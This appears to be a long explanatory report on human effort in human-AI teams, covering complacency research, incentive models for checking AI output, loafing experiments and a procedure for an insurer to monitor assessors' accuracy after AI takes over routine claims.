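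People may also work less hard on the cases they keep because they believe the machine would have flagged anything difficult. An ACC assessor who gets a claim with a rare diagnosis might decide that the diagnosis is genuine and approve the claim without asking whether the accident could have caused the injury, even though the models could not check that either.

The absence of a warning is some evidence that a claim is sound, but often weaker evidence than people assume. Suppose ten of every 100 referred claims contain a hidden problem, and the AI detects half of them and raises no false alarms. Of the 95 claims that arrive without a warning, five (about 5 per cent) still contain a problem. The assessor should therefore be about half as suspicious of an unflagged claim as of referred claims in general, but an assessor who thinks the AI catches everything won't be suspicious at all.

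The remaining belief is that someone or something will correct my errors. It concerns what happens after a decision, and people can hold it without having a view of how good the AI is or seeing a partner's work. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, researchers had two people inspect the same items without seeing each other's findings or knowing how reliable the other was. The researchers expected both inspectors, including the one who went first, to loaf compared with a sole inspector, since each could assume that the other was looking too.

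In a strictly divided team, an assessor is usually mistaken in expecting anyone to check their decisions. Complaints may be a partial exception, since a claimant whom the insurer wrongly refuses is likely to complain, while one whom it wrongly accepts has no reason to. An assessor who relies on complaints to correct mistakes might therefore refuse claims too readily when in doubt.

An organisation has to correct each belief with different information. Reporting the AI's error rate on routine claims would help correct the belief that its part needs no checking. To interpret a missing flag, the assessor needs to know which problems the AI looks for and how many it misses. An assessor who expects someone else to correct their errors needs to know that nobody reviews the file after them.

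### Where attention goes when people have several tasks

Research on complacency suggests that people who relax around reliable machines do not necessarily relax about their own work. In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey found some evidence that complacency is worse when people have manual tasks to do while monitoring an automated one. People's attention tends to go to the manual tasks at the expense of the automated one.

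When people trust a machine and shift their attention to their manual tasks, they monitor the machine less well but may do better on the tasks they keep. For example, an assessor who stops worrying about routine claims has more time for the difficult ones. If the extra time raised their accuracy on difficult claims from 85 to 90 per cent, the team would get 935 claims right instead of 920.

Parasuraman and Manzey's finding depends on how reliable people think the machine is. People keep watching a machine they think is unreliable even when they have other work. So when they stop watching one they think is reliable, they have decided, perhaps without realising it, that it can be left alone, and have not simply run out of attention. If the machine can be left alone, this is a sensible use of limited attention and largely what the designer intends when dividing work between people and machines.

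But the finding concerns how busy people divide their attention, and does not show how much effort they make in total. Someone with three tasks and time for two has to neglect something, while an assessor who used to decide 1,000 claims and now decides 300 may not be under that pressure. According to Walker and colleagues (2015), people's attention typically shrinks to fit the demands of the task. Work left over after automation could therefore get more attention in a busy office and less in a quiet one. Many organisations automate to cut staff, so the remaining people may stay busy, with a larger number of difficult cases and little time for each.

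### When checking stops being worth it

People may also work less hard even when they have no false beliefs, because the effort isn't worth it to them. Bastani and Cachon apply this reasoning to people who check an AI's work, and call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. The employer can't see how carefully the employee checks, so it has to pay for correct results. But as the AI improves, the results depend less on the employee's checking.

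Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the model. The AI proposes an answer to every case. The employee can submit it unchanged, at no effort, or look for a mistake. If the AI is right, looking changes nothing. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the employee misses the error, so

accuracy = 1 − (AI error rate × chance of missing an error)

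An employee who earns a bonus for each correct answer will therefore check only if

bonus × AI error rate × gain in detection > cost of effort

Here the gain in detection is how much checking raises the chance of catching an error. Suppose checking raises that chance from zero to 0.5, and the employee values the time and trouble of checking a case at $1. If the AI's error rate is 10 per cent, the bonus has to be at least $20, since 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the bonus has to be at least $200.

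| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct answer | Average bonus paid per case | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Bonuses paid per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $19 | 50 | $380 |
| 1% | $200 | $199 | 5 | $39,800 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1,999 | 0.5 | about $4 million |

The employer pays so much because it cannot tell whether the employee checked a correct answer or simply accepted it from the AI, so it ends up paying the bonus on nearly every case. In an interview for Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon puts this more mildly, saying the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high".

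Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. This also holds when only a random sample of answers is verified, as long as pay depends on the sampled answers in the same way. More elaborate schemes, such as a large prize for an almost perfect record, might cost less. The minimum that Yin and colleagues prove for those schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the error rate, though still without limit as errors become rarer. When the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, this minimum doubles for an employee who values every dollar equally, rather than rising tenfold.

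The result also depends on pay never being negative. If the insurer could fine an employee $200 for each wrong answer, it would create the same incentive as a $200 bonus for each right one. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an employee who checks would pay a fine on about five cases in 1,000, or $1 per case on average. A wage of $2 a case would cover that and the effort. But one unlucky miss would cancel the pay for 100 cases, so few people would take the job.

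The "bonus" in the formula can also stand for non-financial reasons to get a case right, such as professional pride or concern for a patient. A nurse who values catching an error at $1,000 would keep checking until the AI's error rate fell below 0.2 per cent. The paradox is therefore less alarming for dedicated staff, but it remains. Wharton advises managers in its summary of the research that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

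The model probably underestimates the problem in two other ways. First, it assumes that the employee knows the true error rate. An employee who overtrusts the AI and thinks it errs in 1 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 10 per cent, would want a $200 bonus for checking that should require only $20. Second, the illustration keeps the gain in detection at 0.5 however rare errors become, but the gain would shrink if people get worse at spotting errors they seldom see. At a gain of 0.25, the bonus needed for an AI with a 1 per cent error rate would be $400.

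According to Wharton, an employer facing these costs may delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work unchecked and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Wharton also suggests looking for an AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable, which would help the employer decide which cases people should check. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, and all ten fall within 100 cases that people can recognise in advance, so the error rate in that group is 10 per cent. The employer can pay the $20 bonus on those 100 cases and leave the other 900 to the AI. It would catch the same five errors as if people checked everything, but pay about $1,900 in bonuses instead of $199,000.

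### When the case is theirs alone

In these calculations, the AI has already answered the case before the person looks at it. In the divided team, the assessor starts a difficult claim with no answer to submit. Suppose they get 85 per cent of such claims right when they are careful and 70 per cent when they are not. Careful work then raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.15, and it pays if

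bonus × 0.15 > cost of effort

If the effort costs $1, a bonus of $6.67 is enough. Investigating a difficult claim properly probably costs more than glancing over an AI's answer, but even at $10 the bonus would be only about $67. The formula no longer includes the AI's error rate, so the assessor would have the same reason to be careful with difficult claims even if the insurer's AI never erred on routine ones.

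This favours dividing cases over having a person check them all, and giving the person real authority over their share. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* warns that handing too much authority to AI can reduce people's motivation, for instance by making investors less inclined to research alternatives. But sole responsibility motivates a person only if the employer can judge their work on the cases they keep and rewards them for their own results.

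When a bonus depends on a team target, a better AI can give people less reason to be careful. Suppose an AI handles an insurer's routine claims, an assessor handles the rest, and the assessor gets a bonus if the team gets at least 900 of 1,000 claims right. With the original AI, the team can expect to get 920 right if the assessor is careful and 875 if not, so the bonus encourages care. Now suppose a better AI gets 99 per cent of the routine claims right. The team can then expect to get 903 right even if the assessor is careless. The assessor would probably collect the bonus anyway, and so loses most of the reason to be careful, even though the AI has improved only on the routine claims.

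Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model this kind of free-riding in finance, where people and AI do different tasks within the same investment project. In their model, a better AI makes the project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off. This raises the worker's rent, which is the extra pay, above what they would otherwise accept, needed to make slacking unattractive. A worker can therefore earn more because the AI improved at a task the worker doesn't do. Separating the tasks does not prevent free-riding if everyone's reward still depends on the same outcome.

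Routing can also weaken the incentive to work hard. If a system like Mou and colleagues' sends fewer cases to assessors who stop trying, those paid by the case would lose money, but those on a salary would have less work for the same pay.

Sole responsibility also depends on the person working alone. An assessor with a difficult claim can ask a general-purpose chatbot for an opinion and submit its answer. Officially, the work would still be divided, but the assessor would again have to decide whether an AI's answer is worth checking. Checking would seem worthwhile less often with a better chatbot.

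Even when people use AI openly and keep full control of the task, it can make careful work more expensive for the employer. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who chooses between high and low effort. High effort always succeeds, while low effort succeeds with probability q. If the employer pays only for success, the wage that makes high effort worthwhile is

wage ≥ (cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q)

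If high effort costs the worker $10, low effort costs $6, and low effort succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the wage has to be at least $4 / 0.3, or $13.33, to make high effort worthwhile. Suppose the worker then gets an AI that drafts a passable decision letter in seconds but helps less with investigating the facts, so high effort now costs $9 and low effort $3. Both cost less than before, but the difference between them has grown from $4 to $6, so the wage has to rise to $20.

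Fahn and colleagues show that firms can replace demanding, well-paid jobs with narrower, worse-paid ones that require only acceptable work, even when the demanding jobs would create more total value. In some cases, this also lowers the firm's profits. People would then put less effort into the tasks they keep because their employer no longer asks for more.

This depends on AI saving more effort on acceptable work than on excellent work, an assumption Fahn and colleagues base on studies of writing, customer support and other work. The formula gives the opposite result for an AI that mainly helps with the careful part, for instance by finding medical records relevant to a disputed injury. If that AI cut the cost of high effort from $10 to $7 and left low effort at $6, the gap would be $1. A wage of $3.33 would then remove the temptation to cut corners, but the insurer would still have to pay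 at least $7 to cover the cost of the work.

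## What experiments show about effort in human-machine teams

In theory, an assessor has several reasons to take less care over difficult claims once an AI handles the rest. To test whether people do, researchers would have to give a machine one part of a job and a person another, then compare that person with someone doing the same part with no machine involved. Few experiments come close to this. In many, the person and the machine work on the same part, so lower effort may only mean that the person is leaving that part to the machine. In others, researchers compare people who have a machine partner with people who have a human one, but not with people working alone.

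### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

The clearest sign of reduced attention comes from a task in which people repeated a robot's work. For *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received images on which a robot arm called Panda appeared to have marked the defects, and they had to find any missed defects and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had actually supplied the marks, and Panda only passed a webcam over some boards. The marks were complete for the first 240 images, but in the last 80 they left out five of the 24 defects.

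Each image stayed blurred except inside a small window that the participant moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board people looked at and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90 per cent of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds an image at the start to 11 at the end, with no significant difference between the groups on either measure. Both groups also said afterwards that they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Yet people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects that Panda missed, while people following Panda found 3.3.

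This difference is statistically fragile. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The test statistic, Z = −1.83, would give a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-sided test, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result is based on five defects and about 20 people in each group. The sample was also only big enough to detect large differences between the groups, so the study can't establish that both groups searched for equally long.

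Cymek and colleagues suggest that people following the robot looked at the circuit boards without taking in what they saw. They cite a study by Manzey and colleagues in which people opened the information they needed to spot an automated system's error, but missed the error and didn't know what the information had been. Most pilots in a study by Sarter and colleagues likewise scanned the display showing the current flight mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation. If something similar happened with the circuit boards, people can put in less effort while still carrying out every visible step of the task, and records of time spent or areas viewed won't show the drop.

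Lower effort is only one possible explanation. By the last block, people working alone had been finding about 19 defects in every 80 images, while people following Panda had gone through 240 images without needing to find any. The Panda group therefore had less practice, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter even when they are trying. A fairer comparison would give the people working alone boards with equally few defects.

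Whatever the cause, the experiment shows how a team can pass the test for complementarity while its human member misses defects that people working alone would catch. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and people working alone found about 77 (80 per cent). Assuming that people following Panda left its correct marks in place, their teams found 94.3 on average, more than Panda or people alone. If they had caught the defects Panda missed as often as people working alone did, their teams would have found 95.2. A factory that tracked only the total would see a detection rate of 98 per cent instead of 99.

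People also make less effort when they repeat another person's work, and there the drop can be easier to see. The second checkers in Cymek and Manzey's experiment, for example, did fewer checks. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) studied people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system. Those who expected no individual feedback cross-checked the system less than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer of its failures, so the team did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone. Lower motivation is a likely explanation for the difference, because expecting feedback would not have made the failures easier to see.

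AI advice creates a similar overlap. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues had 239 participants make criminal justice decisions with AI recommendations, under eight conditions. They tried to induce algorithmic loafing by showing some people the AI making one correct decision after another. Making the decision process more transparent mostly made no difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only explanations were better at overruling it, and those who had seen the run of correct decisions did poorly.

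People who have seen an AI give only correct answers have some reason to accept its next one, so this result reflects both a reluctance to think and a fair inference from the AI's record. The same is true of the slight fall in effort among the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues.

### Writing advertisements with an AI agent

When a person and an AI agent share a document, they can divide the work however they like. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 participants to work with another person or with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could send messages, write and edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit a finished advertisement. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but nearly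 everyone paired with an agent recognised it as an AI.

| | With an AI agent, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Direct edits to the text, per person | 73% fewer |
| Messages sent, per person | 56% more |
| Share of the text work done by the partner | 58%, against 50% |
| Advertisements submitted, per person | 50% more |
| Rated quality of the text (7-point scale) | 0.32 points higher |
| Rated quality of the images (7-point scale) | 0.14 points lower |

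Much of the 73 per cent drop in editing was probably sensible specialisation rather than loafing. GPT-4o wrote good copy, people gave it more of the writing, and independent raters preferred the resulting text. Participants could win $100 prizes for the number and quality of their advertisements, so letting the agent write was a reasonable way to compete. They also stayed involved in the work, sending more messages and devoting a larger share of them to the task. When a participant praised the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes around the message. This is consistent with people handing over writing because they had seen the agent do it well.

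The edit count also overstates how much of the writing people gave up, since their own share of the text fell only from 50 to 42 per cent.

Image quality fell slightly when people worked with an agent. If they had been specialising, they should have put the effort they saved on text into images, which the agent was worse at judging. People may have neglected the images, but human pairs also had two people to judge whether a picture was appealing. Ju and Aral think discussing this gave human pairs their advantage. Among people working with an agent, those who handed over more of the text had slightly higher image ratings, although the difference could be chance.

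People who delegated more submitted fewer advertisements, which hints at loafing, and Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged overall. But participants chose how much to delegate, so people who had little interest from the start may have left more to the agent. Waiting for the agent to respond could also have slowed heavy delegators down.

The overall results would not have helped a manager decide between these explanations. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from human pairs and those from human-AI teams did about equally well, even though the human pairs' advertisements had better images and the human-AI teams' had better text. To tell loafing from specialisation, the researchers would have needed to know how carefully people chose images when working alone, but, as they acknowledge, nobody in the experiment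 did so. The sessions took place in October 2024, and a current agent would probably do more of the work well, so it would make sense to delegate more.

### Adding to work that an AI seems to have started

People may also hold back because a machine has done an earlier stage of the work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested this in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told about half the participants that AI marketing software had written the slogans, and the rest that a marketing professional had. At the end, participants could suggest a slogan of their own, which the researchers used as their measure of voluntary effort.

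About 26 per cent of participants suggested a slogan. Believing that an AI had written the earlier slogans lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13 per cent of the average. The share fell by about 4.5 points in the Netherlands but by less than one point in the United States, where the drop could easily have been due to chance. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary, describes the effects in the two countries as similar. That description fits the results on how meaningful people found the task better than it fits the results on effort. However, the difference between the countries could also be due to chance, so it was reasonable to combine the samples.

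Participants rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, so this fall in effort can't be the loafing that Karau and Williams's theory predicts when a partner performs well. Nikolova and colleagues suggest instead that people saw less value in adding a human contribution once a machine had done the creative part. The AI label did make the task seem less meaningful, but only by about 0.07 standard deviations.

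The measure also differs from effort on a task left to people, because nobody had to write a slogan, whereas an assessor has to decide the difficult claims. The experiment is more informative about optional extras, such as phoning a clinic to settle a doubtful point in a claim that the assessor could decide without the call.

Another experiment with labels did not find lower effort. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the same short story, labelled as written by a human or an AI. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story, but not the time they spent reading it or how much they would pay or work to finish it. Nikolova and colleagues report that, among participants who went on to a one-minute transcription task, those who thought an AI had written the story typed about 19 per cent more words. Only people who had chosen to continue did the transcription,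 so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Even so, these two experiments are weak evidence that an AI label reliably makes people try less.

### Comparing a machine with a colleague

Two studies, one by Ju and Aral and the other by Nikolova and colleagues, compare AI with a human partner or author. If people do less with a machine than with a colleague, working with the machine may have reduced their effort, or working with the colleague may have raised it above what it would be alone.

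In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and Mateo (2019) studied what happens to social incentives, such as the wish to keep up with others, when robots replace human co-workers. These incentives were powerful under every payment scheme they examined but weaker with robots, which provides some support for the idea that colleagues affect effort. When people were paid per unit, their lack of envy towards robots was especially important. Workers whose colleagues are replaced by robots may therefore slow down but still work as hard as they would alone, which is not loafing in the strict sense.

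Performance can also differ for reasons unrelated to effort. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams clearly beat human-AI teams overall, but not on easy versions of the task. The paper attributes the human-AI teams' trouble on hard versions to the demands of coordinating with the AI and the extra mental load. Someone struggling to predict what a partner will do next might be trying harder than usual and still score worse.

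*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues) raised the possibility that competition with a machine would increase effort. An experiment at Cornell University suggests that a very good machine might reduce it. Lefkowitz (2019), in *In competition, people get discouraged by competent robots*, reports that people who competed with a robot for cash prizes put in slightly less effort when the robot was beating them. They also thought themselves less competent and tended to dislike the robot. They were competing against the robot, not working with it, but an employer that ranked assessors against an AI could create a similar contest.

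Elshan, de Vreede and colleagues (2025) ran a series of experiments on loafing in human-AI teams, reported in *Idle Minds*. They found that the effect of working with an AI depended on how present people perceived the AI to be and how confident they were in their own knowledge. An experienced assessor might therefore respond differently from a new one, even with the same AI and the same claims.

### Filling bags for the same box

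Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in *Social Loafing with Robots*, came closer to a proper division of work. Their participants filled gift bags with specified numbers and colours of cotton balls in six-minute trials, beside either a robot or a human partner. In some trials the partners worked separately. In others both put their finished bags into a shared box, and the researchers told participants that they and their partner were a team and would be evaluated together. The participant's own task was the same in both cases, so the experiment could show whether sharing a result with a robot changed how hard people worked.

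Neither sharing a box nor having a robot rather than a person as a partner measurably changed how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made. People reported putting in the least effort when they shared a box with the robot, but Cymek and colleagues describe this only as a trend.

The circuit-board experiment found nearly the reverse. People said they had tried just as hard, but they found fewer defects. In either experiment, asking people how hard they were working could have misled a manager.

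Output may have held up for several reasons. Onnasch and Panayotidis thought their measures might have been too crude, or that sharing a box might not have felt enough like teamwork. Participants also rated the robot's performance as worse than the human partner's, which in theory should make people less inclined to loaf. Filling bags is also easier to check than deciding a difficult claim, because an observer can count the bags and see whether each one is right. An assessor can put much less thought into a file and still produce a decision that looks the same.

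The work was also only partly divided. The person and the robot had separate bags but did the same job, so either could have done all of it. Neither had a part that particularly suited them.

### Images that an AI leaves to people

The experiment most like the insurer's arrangement used an AI that kept some cases and passed others to people. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, trained this AI to classify distorted images and to predict which ones people would get right. It passed an image to a person when it predicted that a person would do better. The researchers randomly divided 196 online participants into three groups, and each participant classified 20 images.

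One group knew that an AI was choosing their images, and they saw a few that it had already handled. A "hidden delegation" group received images from the same delegated set but believed they were doing the whole task themselves. The third group worked alone on images drawn at random from the full set.

| | Knew about the AI | Hidden delegation | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
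| Satisfaction with the task (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in their own ability (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The AI was good at choosing which images to pass to people. It would have been right on only 60 per cent of those images by itself. The team scored 80.0 per cent overall, compared with 75.8 per cent for the AI alone and 67.1 per cent for people working alone on random images.

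Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues attribute the improvement in people's performance to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a task. They argue that receiving images that suited them made people more confident, which improved both their accuracy and their satisfaction.

Confidence can explain only a small part of the gain in accuracy. Delegation raised the average score by about 3.4 images out of 20, and the researchers estimated that only about 0.5 of those came through confidence. Most of the gain presumably came from giving people images they were good at classifying. Participants rated their confidence after classifying the images, so they may have felt confident because the task had gone well. Differences in confidence account for nearly all of the improvement in satisfaction, but the same timing problem applies.

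The rise from 67 to 84 per cent doesn't show how hard people worked, because the groups saw different kinds of images. Comparing the two groups with delegated images tests for loafing, because both had the same kind of cases but only one knew that an AI was handling the rest. If that knowledge made people careless, the informed group should have scored lower, but it scored 0.8 points higher, a difference well within chance.

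The experiment could have missed a small drop. If the three groups were about equal in size, the results fit anything from a fall of roughly three points to a rise of roughly five. A three-point fall would mean about nine more errors on the insurer's 300 difficult claims. A 15-point fall, like the assessor's drop from 85 to 70 per cent in the earlier example, would be very hard to reconcile with these results.

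People in this experiment also had fewer reasons to loaf than an assessor might. The task took about ten minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, so they had no particular reason to think the team would do well without them. The researchers also measured accuracy but not time or attention, so they would not have noticed if people tried a little less on images that were easy enough to get right anyway, as they may have done.

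### How much of this evidence concerns retained tasks

The table runs from complete overlap between the person's work and the machine's to the clearest division.

| How the work was divided | Study and sample | Comparison | Measure of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person rechecks all of the robot's work | *Lean back or lean in?*: 42 students | Working alone | Area searched, time, reported effort; defects found | No clear difference in effort, but fewer defects found |
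| Person decides after seeing AI advice | Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues: 239 people | Other versions of the task | Accuracy when the AI is wrong; decision time | Poor performance after a run of correct advice |
| Partners divide the work as they like | Ju and Aral: 2,234 people | A human partner | Edits, messages, share of text | Far fewer edits, more messages |
| AI appears to have done an earlier stage | Nikolova and colleagues: 3,628 people | A human author | Offering a slogan | Down 3.4 points, mainly in the Netherlands |
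| Each partner fills bags for a shared box | *Social Loafing with Robots*: laboratory participants | Working separately; a human partner | Bags filled, mistakes, reported effort | Same output, lower reported effort with a robot |
| AI keeps some cases and gives the rest to people | Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues: 196 people | Same kind of cases, without knowing about the AI | Accuracy only | No difference |

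None of these experiments gave a person and an AI different subtasks and compared the person's effort with that of someone doing the same subtasks alone. Xu and colleagues gave people subtasks, but compared the accuracy of the final answer with that of people who answered the whole question. Few such experiments may exist, since Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis included only three that divided the work in advance.

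There is therefore almost no direct evidence that people loaf on the tasks they keep. The strongest sign of reduced attention comes from people rechecking a robot's work, which a strict division of tasks is meant to avoid. In the two experiments where people had their own cases or bags, their measured performance did not fall. This is mildly reassuring, but both experiments used simple tasks and neither lasted long enough for habits to form.

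An insurer or a researcher could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. Three groups of assessors would decide the same difficult claims. The first group would know of no other claims, the second would know that colleagues were deciding the routine ones, and the third would know that an AI was. Comparing the third group with the first would show the effect of having an AI on the team, and the second group's results would show whether people respond the same way to human teammates.

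Such an experiment would need more people than most of the laboratory studies had. Individual scores in the image experiment typically differed from the average by about 12 points. With that much variation, each group would need about 90 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point fall in accuracy, and about 250 for a three-point fall. The experiment would need fewer people if each person decided more claims, and it would also be more realistic. Participants worked for only about 10 minutes on the images, 40 on the advertisements and 90 on the circuit boards, while an assessor might take months to learn that nobody looks closely at the difficult claims.

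## Checking whether people still do their share

Researchers have little direct evidence about how much effort people put into the tasks they keep, so an organisation has to check its own team. Comparing people's work with their own earlier work on the same kinds of case is a better check than the test for complementary team performance, which the insurer's team still passed when the assessor's accuracy on difficult claims fell from 85 to 70 per cent.

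### A baseline and a repeat

For the insurer, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before the AI takes over any claims, run it in the background for a month or two while assessors decide everything as usual. Record which claims it would have left to a person, without telling the assessors.
2. Have senior staff decide a random sample of those claims again, without seeing the assessor's decision or the AI's. Treat their decisions as the right answers, and record the assessors' accuracy on each kind of claim. This is the baseline.
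3. Once the AI is handling the routine claims, check a sample of the retained claims in the same way every few months.
4. Keep running the AI silently on the retained claims, and report the assessors' accuracy separately for those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
5. Once or twice a year, starting before the handover, give the assessors a mixed batch of claims to decide with no AI on the team.

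An assessor who works carelessly should become less accurate on both groups of claims in step 4. If they instead become more accurate on the claims the AI gets right and less accurate on those it gets wrong, they may be copying answers from a chatbot that makes mistakes similar to the AI's.

The solo batches in step 5 help separate lower effort from lost skill. People usually try harder when they know someone is testing them, so the insurer should compare each solo batch with earlier solo batches, and ordinary work with earlier ordinary work.

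| Solo batches | Ordinary retained claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Worse | Less effort, or less time for each claim |
| Worse | Worse | Lost skill, or harder claims |
| Worse | Unchanged | Help from somewhere, such as a chatbot |

People's results with an AI's help can't replace the solo batches. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better while using AI than they did alone afterwards. Working alone, those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

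### Harder cases can look like less effort

Suppose a second assessor also gets 850 of the 1,000 claims right alone, but with 640 of the 700 routine claims and 210 of the 300 difficult ones. When the AI takes over the routine claims, this assessor's recorded accuracy falls from 85 to 70 per cent, although they are working as carefully as before. The first assessor's accuracy fell by the same amount, but that assessor made 45 additional errors. Distinguishing the two cases requires a baseline for each assessor's accuracy on difficult claims.

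Routing will often have this effect, because cases that are hard for an AI tend to be hard for people too, as Xu and colleagues found.

The mix of retained claims can also change after the handover, as it did when ACC lowered its thresholds. To allow for this, the insurer can work out what accuracy to expect from the current mix:

expected accuracy = sum of (share of each kind of claim × baseline accuracy on that kind)

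Suppose assessors originally got 80 per cent of claims with a disputed cause right and 60 per cent of those with a rare diagnosis. With equal numbers of each, they should get 70 per cent right overall. If a better AI takes over many of the disputed claims and leaves assessors with one for every three rare diagnoses, they should get 65 per cent. An assessor who scores 65 per cent is doing as well as before, but a score of 60 per cent is five points lower than the change in claims explains. The correction fails if the AI also takes the easiest rare diagnoses, so it helps to keep some claims from the baseline period and give them to assessors who have not seen them.

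Routing can also hide a decline in effort. People in the image experiment gained 17 points from getting images that suited them. If they had also tried less and lost ten of those points, a manager would still have seen a seven-point improvement.

### How many claims the check needs

The number of claims depends on the size of the fall that the insurer wants to detect. If p₁ is the accuracy at baseline and p₂ the accuracy after the fall, each period needs about

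n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 85 to 70 per cent would need 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118 claims in each period. At 20 minutes a claim, senior staff would spend about 39 hours on each round of checks. Detecting a fall to 75 per cent would need about 250 claims in each period, and a fall to 80 per cent about 900.

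These numbers assume that the claims are independent. Ten claims from the same bus crash provide less information than ten claims from separate accidents. If all 118 claims come from one assessor, they show how that assessor is doing but provide little information about the rest of the team. Claims from several assessors can show how the team is doing, but the insurer needs somewhat more than 118 because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

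Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If nothing changed all year, 12 independent monthly comparisons at the 5 per cent level would have a 46 per cent chance of showing at least one "significant" difference. A manager should see whether a second sample shows the same fall before speaking to anyone about their work.

### When people can see the AI's answers

In many teams, people check an AI's answers instead of dividing the cases with it. Such a team's overall accuracy can stay the same even as people catch far fewer of the AI's errors.

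In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 online raters. Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, led the work. The items included questions about whether a household robot should carry out a plan and whether an AI's message was deceptive. For each item, three people answered without AI help, three saw up to three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three worked through subtasks that Gemini 3 Flash had set and partly filled in. The researchers used the most common answer in each group of three as that group's answer.

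For the suggested answers, the results work out as follows for every 1,000 items.

| | People alone | With suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 items) | 127 (36.7%) | 71 (20.6%) |
| Right where Sonnet was right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Right overall | 625 (62.5%) | 617 (61.7%) |

People given suggestions gave 56 fewer correct answers where Sonnet was wrong and 48 more where it was right, so the total barely changed. With subtasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Some of the errors people no longer caught concerned safety. For detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with suggestions and 84.9 per cent with subtasks.

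The study does not establish that the help caused the fall. The researchers ran the three conditions separately and have no record of assigning people to them at random. They also sorted the items by how each AI answered in a separate test. On some factual questions, the AI could search the web in that test but not while helping people.

The study also measures assisted checking, not how much effort people put into the tasks they keep. Even on the subtasks, people were mostly reviewing. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left nothing blank.

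A lower catch rate doesn't prove that people stopped trying, since a wrong answer can persuade someone who is working hard. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed past intensive-care cases with and without an AI's help. Wrong predictions misled them, but the researchers concluded from further analysis that lack of effort was not the reason.

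For teams that work this way, Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes recording a person's answer before and after they see the AI's. On the cases where the AI is wrong,

change = share right after the advice − share right before it

This corrects for differences in how hard the cases were. Liu recommends also reporting the benefit when the AI is right, because someone who ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score on the first measure. In data on judging art, people who were better at resisting bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good. But as in the house-price experiment, committing to an answer first may change how people behave.

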